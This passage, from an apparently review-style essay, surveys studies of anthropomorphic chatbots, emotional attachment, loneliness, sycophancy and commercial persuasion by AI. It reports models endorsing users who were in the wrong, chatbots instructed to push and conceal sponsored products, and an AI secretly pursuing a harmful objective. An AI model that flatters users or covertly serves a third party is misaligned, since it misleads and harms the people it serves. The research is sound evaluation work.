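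Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also left out the most misleading cues by not letting their chatbot claim to have a body or emotions. The cue-heavy chatbot in the AnthroBench study could make such claims, but that study measured how human the chatbot seemed, not whether people relied on it.

Users' trust may depend more on how capable a chatbot seems than on how human it seems. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* reports that a chatbot's competence affected how much people trusted it but not how human it seemed. A human-like cue might therefore raise reliance when it implies expertise, such as an assistant mentioning its "years on the wards", while an expression of sympathy may not.

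*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that conversations with language models changed people's answers substantially more than conversations with other participants. Because those participants were actually human, the result shows that people can be heavily influenced by an AI for reasons other than how human it seems. Human-like cues may still have an effect, since the models may have argued better or written more than the participants did.

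A direct test of whether human-like cues cause over-reliance would give doctors the same advice, some of it deliberately wrong, from either a plain assistant or a human-like one. It would measure how often doctors kept their own right answers when the advice was wrong. Some human-like versions should claim expertise and others should express only warmth, to show which kind of cue matters. Until researchers run such tests in conversations with real stakes, the evidence from single sessions supports treating human-like cues as a possible cause of over-reliance, but not as a measure of it. Measuring effects that build up over weeks will require longer studies.

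### The case for human-like design

Human-like features can also help people. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that these features can make a system easier and more comfortable to use, and that some users of companion chatbots report social support and short-term relief from loneliness. Colombatto and colleagues cite evidence that face-like features in educational materials improve learning. In the first experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 76% of participants said they would prefer an AI more human-like than the one they had just used. Preferences and longer conversations don't prove that people benefit, but they make it harder to argue for removing every human-like cue.

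Against these benefits, Freire and colleagues set 21 concerns, which they sort into five overlapping categories.

| Category | Examples of concerns |
|---|---|
| Epistemic | Overestimating what the system can do and accepting its answers without scrutiny |
| Affective | Becoming too attached to it, or feeling empathy for needs it may not have |
| Human agency | Losing skills, or acting on false beliefs about the system |
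| Normative | Blaming the system for decisions its makers are responsible for |
| Societal and institutional | Manipulating customers or voters, and weakening human oversight |

The list helps in deciding what to measure, but the evidence behind it is uneven. Freire and colleagues say that few of the studies they reviewed directly manipulated human-like presentation. For example, they discuss three experiments by Shaw and Nave, with 1,372 people, in which faulty AI advice reduced accuracy on reasoning problems, while consulting the AI raised confidence. Those experiments did not test whether human-like cues contributed to either effect.

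Expressions of uncertainty can help users but also mislead them about whether a system has a mind. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports that phrases such as "I might be wrong", an emotional tone and references to a personal past all make language models seem more conscious. But a doctor still needs to know when her AI assistant is unsure. Freire and colleagues suggest a banner that states that confidence in the answer is low and recommends an independent check. The banner would have to reflect how often such answers are wrong, because a model's own expression of doubt is not a reliable estimate. Freire and colleagues also recommend judging such changes by whether they reduce specific harms, since making a system seem less human may not help anyone.

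### Scoring beliefs without settling machine consciousness

No accepted theory of consciousness can settle whether a user who attributes a mind to the system is mistaken, and experts are not unanimous. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 82% of philosophers rejected or leaned against the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, while 3% accepted or leaned towards it. In a later survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, but 25% that they would exist by 2034. An evaluator who marks "conscious" as wrong is therefore relying on a majority opinion that may change.

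Many beliefs about a system can be checked without taking a side. Suppose the doctor has used her assistant for a week. The evaluator could ask her whether these statements are true, false or uncertain:

| Statement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| It worked on a hospital ward before it became an assistant | No language model has had such a job |
| It will remember this patient in a new conversation next week | Look up the product's memory settings and test them |
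| It can see the scan that is open on her screen | Find out what information the product receives |
| Someone at the company reads her conversations as they happen | Ask the company how it monitors them |

The last statement is worth including because, as Freire and colleagues point out, users may assume that a company is watching over a chatbot when it isn't. Whether the memory statement is true depends on the product and can change after an update, so the evaluator has to check the version the doctor used.

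The list of statements about the system should mix true and false ones, or someone who denied everything would get a perfect score. With five of each, a doctor who accepts three false statements and rejects one true one has an over-attribution score of 0.6 and an under-attribution score of 0.2. Reporting "uncertain" answers separately avoids counting them as errors.

Evaluators can score the system's own claims in the same way. If the system says it grew up by the sea, that is false whether or not machines can be conscious. If it says it is sad, an evaluator can record the cue without deciding whether the claim is true. AnthroBench's human raters also agreed most on claims of personal history, though even there their agreement was below 0.67, the level the researchers treat as moderate.

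Ratings of consciousness are still worth collecting as a description of what people think. They are more informative when an evaluator randomly assigns people to a plain version of a model or a human-like version of the same model, with a new name and a warmer tone. If the human-like version gets much higher ratings, its presentation has changed what people believe about the model. Assuming the name and tone don't affect whether the model is conscious, that change in belief is unwarranted, whichever group is closer to the truth.

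People may answer factual questions about a system correctly and still respond to it as if it were a person. Freire and colleagues describe a study in which students spent a week learning to program Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Afterwards, the students found Alexa more intelligent and felt closer to it, and they did not find it significantly less human-like. To test whether training has worked, evaluators therefore need to measure people's knowledge of the system, their impressions of it and their reliance on it separately.

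## Tracking attachment and beliefs over weeks of use

A single session with new users can overstate how much they will enjoy a chatbot and underestimate how much they would miss it, because first impressions fade while habits and beliefs are still forming. If an evaluator questions the doctor after her first afternoon with an AI assistant, her answers will partly reflect its novelty. A month later, she may find its jokes tiresome but still open it in every break, and she may have settled on a view of what kind of thing it is.

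Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the urge to have it again). The two usually go together, but smokers may crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether liking and wanting diverge when people talk to a friendly AI for weeks. Its two main trials involved 3,534 UK adults.

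### Setting the dose of friendliness

The trials varied the strength of an AI's relationship-seeking behaviour, which included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. The researchers controlled this behaviour with a steering vector rather than written instructions, because users can often override instructions by telling the model to behave differently.

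As a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the model's own at one layer:

steered numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

Kirk and colleagues trained their vector on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a warm reply with a cold one. Adding the vector made warm replies more likely, and subtracting it made cold ones more likely. The multiplier λ sets how strongly the vector is applied. The trials set λ to −1 (cold and formal), −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 (warmest). At 0, the model, Llama 3.1 70B, behaved as it normally would.

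To check that this control worked, the researchers ran a separate study in which 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence. They also simulated users who asked the AI to change its manner halfway through a conversation. Models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

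But increasing the vector's strength from −1.5 to 1.5 also raised the model's sycophancy score from 36.9% to 88.6%, though the trials used a slightly narrower range of strengths. Some of the effects attributed to "warmth" may therefore come from the model agreeing more with users.

Testing several strengths, called a dose-response design after the drug trials that use it, shows the shape of an effect as well as its size. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at 0.5 and were lower at 1. Testing only the two extremes would have missed this peak. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer models tended to be more relationship-seeking, and the median 2025 model matched a strength of 0.28, not far below the 0.5 peak.

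### A month of weekday conversations

In the longer trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a strength, a type of conversation (either personal and emotional topics or debates about UK policy) and an AI with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later.

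The main results compare the two warm steering strengths with the two cold ones and leave out the unsteered model, so they measure the difference between a friendly AI and a distant one. Making an ordinary chatbot friendlier would probably have a smaller effect.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging, by about the same amount. They did not find the warm versions more helpful overall, and this did not change significantly over the month. Developers often train models on preferences from single interactions, when a warm model has its biggest advantage.

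### Missing the AI

Every Friday, participants rated their separation distress, meaning how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. On a 100-point scale, it averaged 6.0 points higher with the warm versions. Participants also rated the warm versions 10.3 points higher on how well they felt understood.

Over the month, separation distress rose in every group, slightly faster with the warm versions, while the sense of being understood fell. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI. Some may also have been sad that a paid study was ending, but that can't easily explain the 6-point gap, because the pay was the same for every version. Separation distress was measured with only one question, so Kirk and colleagues added a test of behaviour.

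At the end of the study, participants were told that the AI's servers would be shut down. They could say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time and earned them nothing more. 44% of participants said goodbye, and their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who finished immediately.

Some people may say goodbye out of politeness, so the single-session trial provides a useful baseline. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session. If 44% said goodbye after a month, that implies roughly 28% did after one session. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, and those willing to commit to a month may have been keener on AI from the start.

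Warmth also had a less clear effect on goodbyes than on sadness ratings. People said goodbye most often to moderately warm AI, but they also did so fairly often with the coldest version, and the overall difference between warm and cold was not significant. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. A goodbye is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also asks how people felt about it.

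### One more person in every 23

Averages can hide people who react badly, so Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person's liking and wanting changed. They measured liking by combining ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was, and wanting by separation distress.

| Liking | Wanting | Researchers' label | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | Aligned engagement | 45.2% |
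| Fell | Fell | Aligned disengagement | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | Satiation | 13.8% |
| Fell | Rose | Dependency | 23.0% |

The dependency profile was more common with the warm versions. For every 23 people who used a warm version rather than a cold one, one more person had this profile. Epidemiologists call this figure the number needed to harm, and calculate it by dividing 1 by the difference in risk:

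number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with warm AI − risk with cold AI)

A figure of 23 means a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. The figure was 11, or a difference of about 9 points, for people who discussed emotional topics with a warm AI compared with those who discussed politics with a cold one.

"Harm" is a strong word for this outcome because the profile depends on the direction of each trend. Someone whose enjoyment fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly gets the same label as someone who is struggling to stop. The result also overlaps with the averages, since enjoyment fell with the warm versions and rose with the cold ones. An evaluator could use the profile to decide whom to follow up, but not to diagnose anyone.

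### From attachment to emotional dependence

Emotional dependence means needing a system for comfort or company so much that it is hard to do without. Someone can be attached to a chatbot without being emotionally dependent on it, just as a person can miss a colleague who has moved away and still manage well.

Chandra and others measured attachment and dependency separately in a five-week study. They encouraged 89 people to talk to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports that attachment rose significantly in the first group but dependency did not.

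Continued use of a chatbot when people are no longer paid to use it is better evidence of a habit than what they say they want. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it at some point, compared with 62% of the game players who answered. Only six of the Replika users were still using it.

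This seems to conflict with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which people who had used a warm AI rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher than people who had used a cold one. But that trial asked about intentions, and people could want AI companionship more after using a warm AI than a cold one and still prefer Wordle. The follow-up also doesn't rule out dependence in a few people. Six users who couldn't stop would matter even if the other 59 had lost interest.

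How people come to use a chatbot probably also affects whether they grow attached to it. Guingrich and Graziano describe a study by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people were told to get to know a chatbot called Mitsuku over seven short sessions. They liked it less over time and did not come to see it as a friend. In interviews by Skjuve and others, 28 people already using Replika described relationships that had formed gradually. The two studies differed in their users as well as their chatbots, since people who download a companion app want something from it and those who dislike it soon leave.

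### What people come to believe

Warmth had a larger effect on how people saw the AI than on how much they missed it. On a 100-point scale from tool to friend, people in the month-long trial rated the warm versions 14.5 points closer to friend, although on average they still placed the AI nearer to tool. The difference was there by the end of the first week and then stayed about the same, so a week might have been long enough to measure the effect on this belief.

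Kirk and colleagues also asked how conscious AI assistants in general seem and, separately, whether they really are conscious. People who had used a warm version rated AI assistants 11.0 points higher on seeming conscious, and 4.9 points higher on actually being conscious, feeling emotions or being aware of themselves. Most participants still thought that AI was not truly conscious. A quick attribution scale might measure only how conscious AI seems, which would have made the change in belief look more than twice as large.

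In the single-session trial, warmth had no significant effect on belief in actual consciousness. The researchers take this as a sign that beliefs about AI in general need repeated exposure to change, but the timing of the questions could also explain it. People in the month-long trial answered at the end of their last week, whereas those in the single-session trial answered after a month without the AI. A single conversation might have changed their beliefs for a day or two, which the later questions would have missed. An evaluator could test this by questioning both groups immediately and again a month later.

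Warmth also encouraged the false belief that the AI remembered people. Among those whose AI had no memory of previous conversations, people with a warm version rated it 13.2 points higher for seeming to remember them. If the doctor thinks the assistant already knows about a patient's allergy, she may not mention it again.

People's beliefs about a chatbot may also affect how they think it has changed their lives. In the Replika trial, people who more strongly wanted company at the start attributed more human qualities to the chatbot. Those who saw it as more human also reported a bigger effect on their relationships, usually for the better. Guingrich and Graziano estimate that anthropomorphisation accounted for 57% of the link between wanting company and reporting such effects.

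But the study did not randomise how human the chatbot seemed, and the same people answered all the questions, so some may have given higher ratings to everything. The word-game group is a useful check on this, because people who attributed more human qualities to the games also reported bigger effects on their relationships, though the link was weaker. On a separate scale of social health, people who saw Replika as more human scored no better or worse than the rest.

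### No measurable gain in wellbeing

Kirk and colleagues found that, after a month, the warm AI had not significantly improved people's emotional or social health compared with the cold version. People's attachment to the warm AI would be less worrying if it had formed because the AI was good for them. The health scores combined answers to four established questionnaires on loneliness, social connection, anxiety and depression, and general wellbeing. The difference between the versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health, with margins of error narrow enough to rule out anything but small effects. Warm versions did put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

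The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics. However, they were no worse off than people in the single-session trial, while the politics group was a little better off. The researchers therefore suggest that emotional conversations may be more a missed opportunity than a direct harm. This interpretation relies on comparing two trials that people were not randomly assigned to, and the differences are tiny.

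The conversations were also short, and people picked from a set list of topics. Someone who seeks out a companion app late at night may benefit more from it, or be harmed more. The model was an open model from 2024, far smaller than the leading systems, and people might find a more capable one better to talk to.

### Why the trials disagree about loneliness

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, by text, in a neutral voice or in a more engaging one. The researchers also varied whether people talked about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. None of these assigned conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or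 problematic use. (Four of the authors worked at OpenAI.)

People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, but the researchers had not assigned how long each person used it. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use it more. To separate the two, an evaluator could randomly assign people to use a chatbot for five, 20 or 40 minutes a day, much as Kirk and colleagues varied friendliness.

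A much larger trial found harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. Loneliness and depressive feelings rose among those asked to talk to an AI, their life satisfaction fell, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that people enjoyed the conversations.

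Ruo-Ning Li and others at the University of British Columbia (UBC) had 296 first-year students spend two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only texting another student reduced loneliness (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026).

| Trial | Length | What it compared | Effect on loneliness or social health |
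|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Warm AI and cold AI | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Text and voice, and types of topic | No significant difference |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Replika and word games | No significant difference |
| UBC | 2 weeks | A chatbot, a fellow student and a journal | Less loneliness only with a fellow student |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Daily personal AI conversations and life as usual | More loneliness with AI |

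Much of the disagreement may come from what each trial compared. Everyone in the trials by Kirk and colleagues and Fang and colleagues talked to an AI, so if every version had made people lonelier by the same amount, comparing the versions would have shown no difference. Their results are therefore compatible with the French result.

The Replika trial did include people without a chatbot, but only 155 participants finished it. With groups that small, it could reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more, and any effect of chatbots on loneliness is probably smaller than that. Its comparison group also spent ten minutes a day alone with a screen, playing word games. If chatbots harm people by taking time from friends and family, the word games could do the same.

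The French participants also had to talk about personal matters every day. Fréget told Osmonbekov that such conversations might sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", leaving people less inclined to go out. This is a guess, though it fits the slightly worse emotional health of people who discussed emotional topics in the UK trial. The daily instruction to confide in a machine may instead have reminded people that they had nobody else to confide in. That could explain the higher loneliness ratings more easily than the extra dinners eaten alone.

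The choice of questionnaire can change whether chatbot use appears to come before loneliness or after it. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported feeling lonelier on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not significantly predict any later change, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

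## Measuring divergence between the system's aims and the user's

The trials of daily chatbot use measured how weeks of conversation affected people, but not whether the AI was working towards what they wanted. To measure that, an evaluator needs a proxy for the user's aim to compare with what the system did. The best proxy depends on how the system's behaviour diverges from that aim.

| How the system diverges | In the consultation | What can stand for the user's aim |
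|---|---|---|
| It misreads what the user wants | The doctor needs to know whether to send the man to hospital, and gets a long explanation of asthma | A goal she wrote down beforehand |
| It seeks her approval at her expense | The assistant praises her first hunch | A later judgement, once the outcome is known |
| It serves a third party | The assistant steers her towards a sponsor's drug | The choice she would make with full information |

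A single reply can fit more than one row. If the assistant agrees that the man has asthma, it may have overlooked the calf, it may be flattering the doctor, or it may be favouring a sponsor that sells inhalers. An evaluator can often tell these causes apart by rerunning the case with one thing changed. If the diagnosis follows whatever hunch the doctor types, the assistant is seeking approval. If it changes when the developer's instructions name a different sponsor, the assistant is serving a third party. If neither change makes a difference, the assistant has probably misread the doctor or lacks the medical knowledge. Reruns don't need a live user, but they don't show whether the doctor was misled.

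### When the system misreads the user

An aim is easiest to write down when it is a list of conditions. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) used such lists in *Beyond Oracle Communication* to build Drift-Bench++, a benchmark for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions). Each simulated user has a hidden goal, such as a product with certain features below a certain price. The user's opening request departs from that goal in one of 11 ways, for example by leaving out a condition or giving a wrong value.

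The researchers check each flawed request before using it. Two language models must independently identify the same difference between the request and the goal. Software then carries out both versions of the task to confirm that the flaw has the intended effect. For example, leaving out a price limit should let in products that the user would reject.

The goal can also change partway through, without the user fully announcing it. Sometimes this happens as the user's patience runs down. At other times the agent's own question prompts it, much as a customer may realise that she wants a warmer coat only when the shop assistant asks about the lining. Patience follows a simple rule:

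patience left = patience before − cost of the agent's latest question or proposal

A rejected proposal uses up more of the simulated user's patience than a question does, which discourages guessing. But once that patience runs out, the agent can't ask anything else and has to act on what it knows. Zhang and colleagues report that stronger forms of interaction consistently helped, though agents remained far from the results possible with perfect communication. They also found these failures in the logs of a deployed product. However, the simulated users change their minds according to fixed rules, and real people may do so at other times and for other reasons.

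An evaluator could use the same idea with live users. Suppose the doctor lists four conditions before she starts: decide whether the man needs hospital today, do it without a scan, take under ten minutes, and produce a note for his file. During the conversation she decides she needs a referral letter instead of the note. The assistant helps her decide without a scan and writes the note, but takes more than ten minutes and never drafts the letter. It has met three of her four original conditions but only two of her final four, which suggests that it kept working towards a goal she had abandoned.

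Writing down a goal may lead people to type clearer requests than usual, which would make the assistant look better. The evaluator could check this by asking only a random half of the participants to write one down. A deeper problem is that people don't always know what matters to them until something goes wrong.

Diaries can help measure this divergence. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers who used language models as research assistants to keep a "misalignment diary" for two weeks before a workshop. Participants were to record "moments where the AI's response didn't quite fit the situation" and note what they had been trying to do, where the response diverged from what they expected and how they reacted. In the workshops, they discussed which of their values had been at risk.

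The participants mostly described unexpected responses and breakdowns in the task or the social exchange, rather than abstract ethical violations. They also identified values at risk, such as research integrity and sustainability, that few people would think to list before asking for help with a literature review. They proposed deliberately not engaging with the AI as one response, and an evaluator who studied only conversations would miss users who did this.

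The diaries came from only 12 people, recruited through personal academic networks, so they provide examples of problems but not a rate. People also wrote entries only when something seemed wrong, so nobody knows how many conversations went well. Asking for an entry after every fifth conversation, good or bad, would give an evaluator a rough rate. But diaries would still miss flattery that users enjoyed and sponsors they didn't suspect.

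Satisfaction scores have the same weakness. If the assistant drops one of the doctor's conditions and she doesn't notice, she may still rate it highly. Similarly, some participants in the CheckMate study rated incorrect proofs as correct because they could not check them. The doctor may also give a low rating to an assistant that understood her correctly but told her the man had to go to hospital on a Friday evening.

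### When the system seeks approval

Sycophancy is hard to measure in personal advice because the questions often have no factual answer. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, the model has flattered the user by contradicting them. A test that measures only agreement with the user's stated opinion would miss this.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, therefore counted how often models endorsed what users had done. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of actions in a separate set of statements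 about harmful behaviour, such as forging a supervisor's signature. (These percentages leave out replies that took no clear position.)

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how such replies affect readers. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict adapted from the forum and read one reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI over eight turns. The table shows how much sycophancy changed participants' ratings on seven-point scales.

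| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, participants who talked to the sycophantic AI were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, which included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing their own behaviour. In letters to the other person, about 75% of participants who had received non-sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

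Changing the tone of the reply or telling people that a person had written it made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. People trusted the supposed human adviser more, but sycophancy influenced them just as much when they thought it came from an AI. Removing every human-like cue would probably not have reduced this harm.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chat, they were also 13% more likely to say they would use the AI again for similar questions. A developer choosing between the two versions on these ratings would have picked the sycophantic one, as OpenAI did when it released its flattering version of GPT-4o. But high ratings don't prove that an AI is sycophantic, since someone who really was in the right would presumably also be pleased to hear it.

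The experiments had no neutral AI for comparison because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The results therefore compare an AI that endorses the user with one that disapproves, and some of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. In the imagined conflicts, the forum had judged that the participant's side was in the wrong. But nobody heard the other side of the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel sure of themselves. Willingness to apologise is also only an intention, and people may act differently once they have calmed down.

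A later judgement would be better evidence of whether the advice served the user. A month after the conversation, an evaluator could ask participants whether they had apologised, how things stood with the other person and whether they were glad they had followed the advice. But the AI may have influenced this judgement too. Someone it persuaded that she had done nothing wrong may still think so a month later, and blame the other person for the silence. Independent judges could check her judgement by reading both people's accounts. The doctor's case is simpler because the scan will show whether there was a clot, however pleased she was to have her hunch confirmed.

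### When the system serves a third party

A system that serves someone else's interests may still give the user something acceptable, so the divergence is hard to see in any one case. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, solved this problem by choosing the sponsored products at random. In two experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers browsed a catalogue of 5,495 titles and picked one to receive. One in five of the books they saw was secretly "sponsored". Because these were chosen at random, they were no better or worse on average than the others, and people who ignored the promotion should have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

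Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers varied what the chatbot did with the sponsored books and how openly it did so.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 11.7% | 4.00 |
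| Chatbot, sponsored books first but neutrally described | 26.8% | 10.7% | 4.19 |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 4.16 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 4.11 |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 4.11 |

Putting the sponsored books first had little effect, but persuasion had a very large one. A short calculation gives an idea of how many people the chatbot moved. If 20% would have chosen a sponsored book anyway, then 80% would not have, and the persuasive chatbot raised the total by 41.2 percentage points:

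share of those people moved = (61.2 − 20) / (100 − 20) ≈ 0.52

So the chatbot changed the choice of about half of the people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored book. This is a net figure, since the sales talk may have put some people off sponsored books. When the chatbot concealed its intent, it still changed the choice of about a quarter of them. The results were similar for all five models.

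Satisfaction was almost identical whether the chatbot described the books neutrally (4.19) or pushed the sponsored ones (4.16). People were also about equally confident that their book was a good fit. A company that monitored only these scores would not detect that its chatbot was changing the choices of about four in ten customers.

Asking people whether they noticed any bias works a little better, but some will say yes whether or not they did. Of the people who used the search page, 11.7% reported bias, and the books they named as favoured were sponsored only 24.4% of the time, which is close to guessing. Among those who reported bias in the openly persuasive chatbot, the books they named were sponsored 80.1% of the time. Asking which products the system favoured therefore helps to separate detection from general suspicion.

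In the transcripts, the persuasive chatbot wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and often added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. Criticising the alternatives was more strongly associated with success than praising the sponsored book, although the researchers did not vary these tactics experimentally. Demonstrably false praise was rare, so checking the chatbot's claims for accuracy would miss most of these tactics. An evaluator would have to compare how it described each option, and randomising which book is sponsored makes that comparison fair.

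### Choosing again after the debrief

Salvi and colleagues tested whether people stood by their choices by offering them $1 in place of the book. They repeated the offer after a debrief that explained the experiment and revealed which books were sponsored, so the second choice is close to a fully informed one.

Before the debrief, 37.6% of those who had used the persuasive chatbot kept their book, compared with 33.1% of those who had used the search page, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the chatbot had created real conviction. But the books cost $7.40 on average, and about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar, so most people can't have cared much which book they got. It is easier to steer a choice like that than a choice between two treatments for a patient.

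After the debrief, the share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in all three versions that tried to persuade, to 32.4% with the persuasive chatbot. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels from the start, so they seem to have learned something new from the debrief about what the chatbot had been doing. With the search page, the share fell by only 1.2 points, which was not significant.

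The second choice is a limited measure of what people wanted. It offered only the same book or the dollar, so participants couldn't indicate that they now wished they had picked a different novel. Those who took the dollar both times didn't reveal which book they preferred. Some people may have rejected a book they would have enjoyed because they resented the manipulation, while others may have kept theirs to avoid admitting that it had worked.

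It would be better to let people choose again from all the books they had seen, with neutral descriptions and the sponsored books marked. People who had used a neutral chatbot should get the same chance, because some would switch without any manipulation. If 30% of people who had used the persuasive chatbot switched, compared with 10% of those who had used the neutral one, the difference of 20 percentage points would be a reasonable estimate of the share of people the persuasive chatbot had led away from what they wanted.

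### Noticing influence and resisting it

The warning and labels nearly doubled the share of people who reported bias, from 22.3% to 39.9%, but most people still chose a sponsored book. The share choosing one fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant change, though the data don't rule out a moderate benefit. The researchers also ran the labelled version about three weeks after the unlabelled one, rather than randomly assigning people between the two.

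*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, August 2026) found a different mismatch between noticing manipulation and resisting it. The study tested a browser tool with an animated dog that warns people about a chatbot's manipulative behaviour, including sycophancy, favouring a brand and slipping in content the user didn't ask for. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to behave in these ways. A control group had no tool. The others had one of four versions, which either explained the tactics in advance or gave warnings as they occurred, and either did or did not require the user to respond.

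Simple warnings during the conversation reduced the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. None of the other versions had a significant effect, including one that made people stop and reflect by writing a response to each warning (63.0%). But with only about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a smaller effect.

Participants could also flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% never flagged a message that was. The warnings did not significantly change how often people flagged messages or how aware of manipulation they said they were. Sycophancy was the tactic people flagged least (4.0% of the time) and followed most (77.0%). The warnings may have made people more careful without their being able to say why. But flagging takes effort and earned them little, so a participant may have noticed a tactic and chosen another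 hotel without flagging it.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, October 2026) tested more detailed warnings in a study of 488 people seeking advice from an AI that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some used an interface called DISARM, which labelled manipulative messages, highlighted the wording, named the tactic and explained what hidden incentive it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the AI's objective than those of people without DISARM. They also saw the advice as more biased and the AI as less reliable and less ethical.

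These results are more compatible with the book experiments than they seem. Salvi and colleagues suspect that a "Sponsored" label told people about the product without showing them that the chatbot's arguments were a sales pitch. DISARM explained the pitch as it happened. Its participants also had more reason to resist, because harmful advice hurts people who follow it, whereas someone can sensibly choose to read a novel they know is sponsored.

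Every participant in the DISARM trial talked to a manipulative AI, so the trial doesn't show whether people would be just as suspicious of honest advice with the same warnings. Testing this would require an honest AI that the interface sometimes flags by mistake, just as a study with seeded errors needs some error-free tasks.

An evaluator should therefore record whether each person noticed the influence and whether they resisted it, rather than reporting two separate averages. People who noticed the influence and followed it anyway may have had good reasons, which are worth asking about. Those who followed it without noticing need protection most, and the averages can't show how many did so.

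### When a changed mind is legitimate

Measuring how far a user's beliefs moved can't show on its own whether an AI thought partner shares the user's aims, because a useful partner also changes people's minds. If a doctor suspects asthma but changes her diagnosis after the assistant points out that a swollen calf makes a clot more likely, the assistant has done its job. The measure would give the same result if the assistant had frightened her into the new diagnosis to sell a drug.

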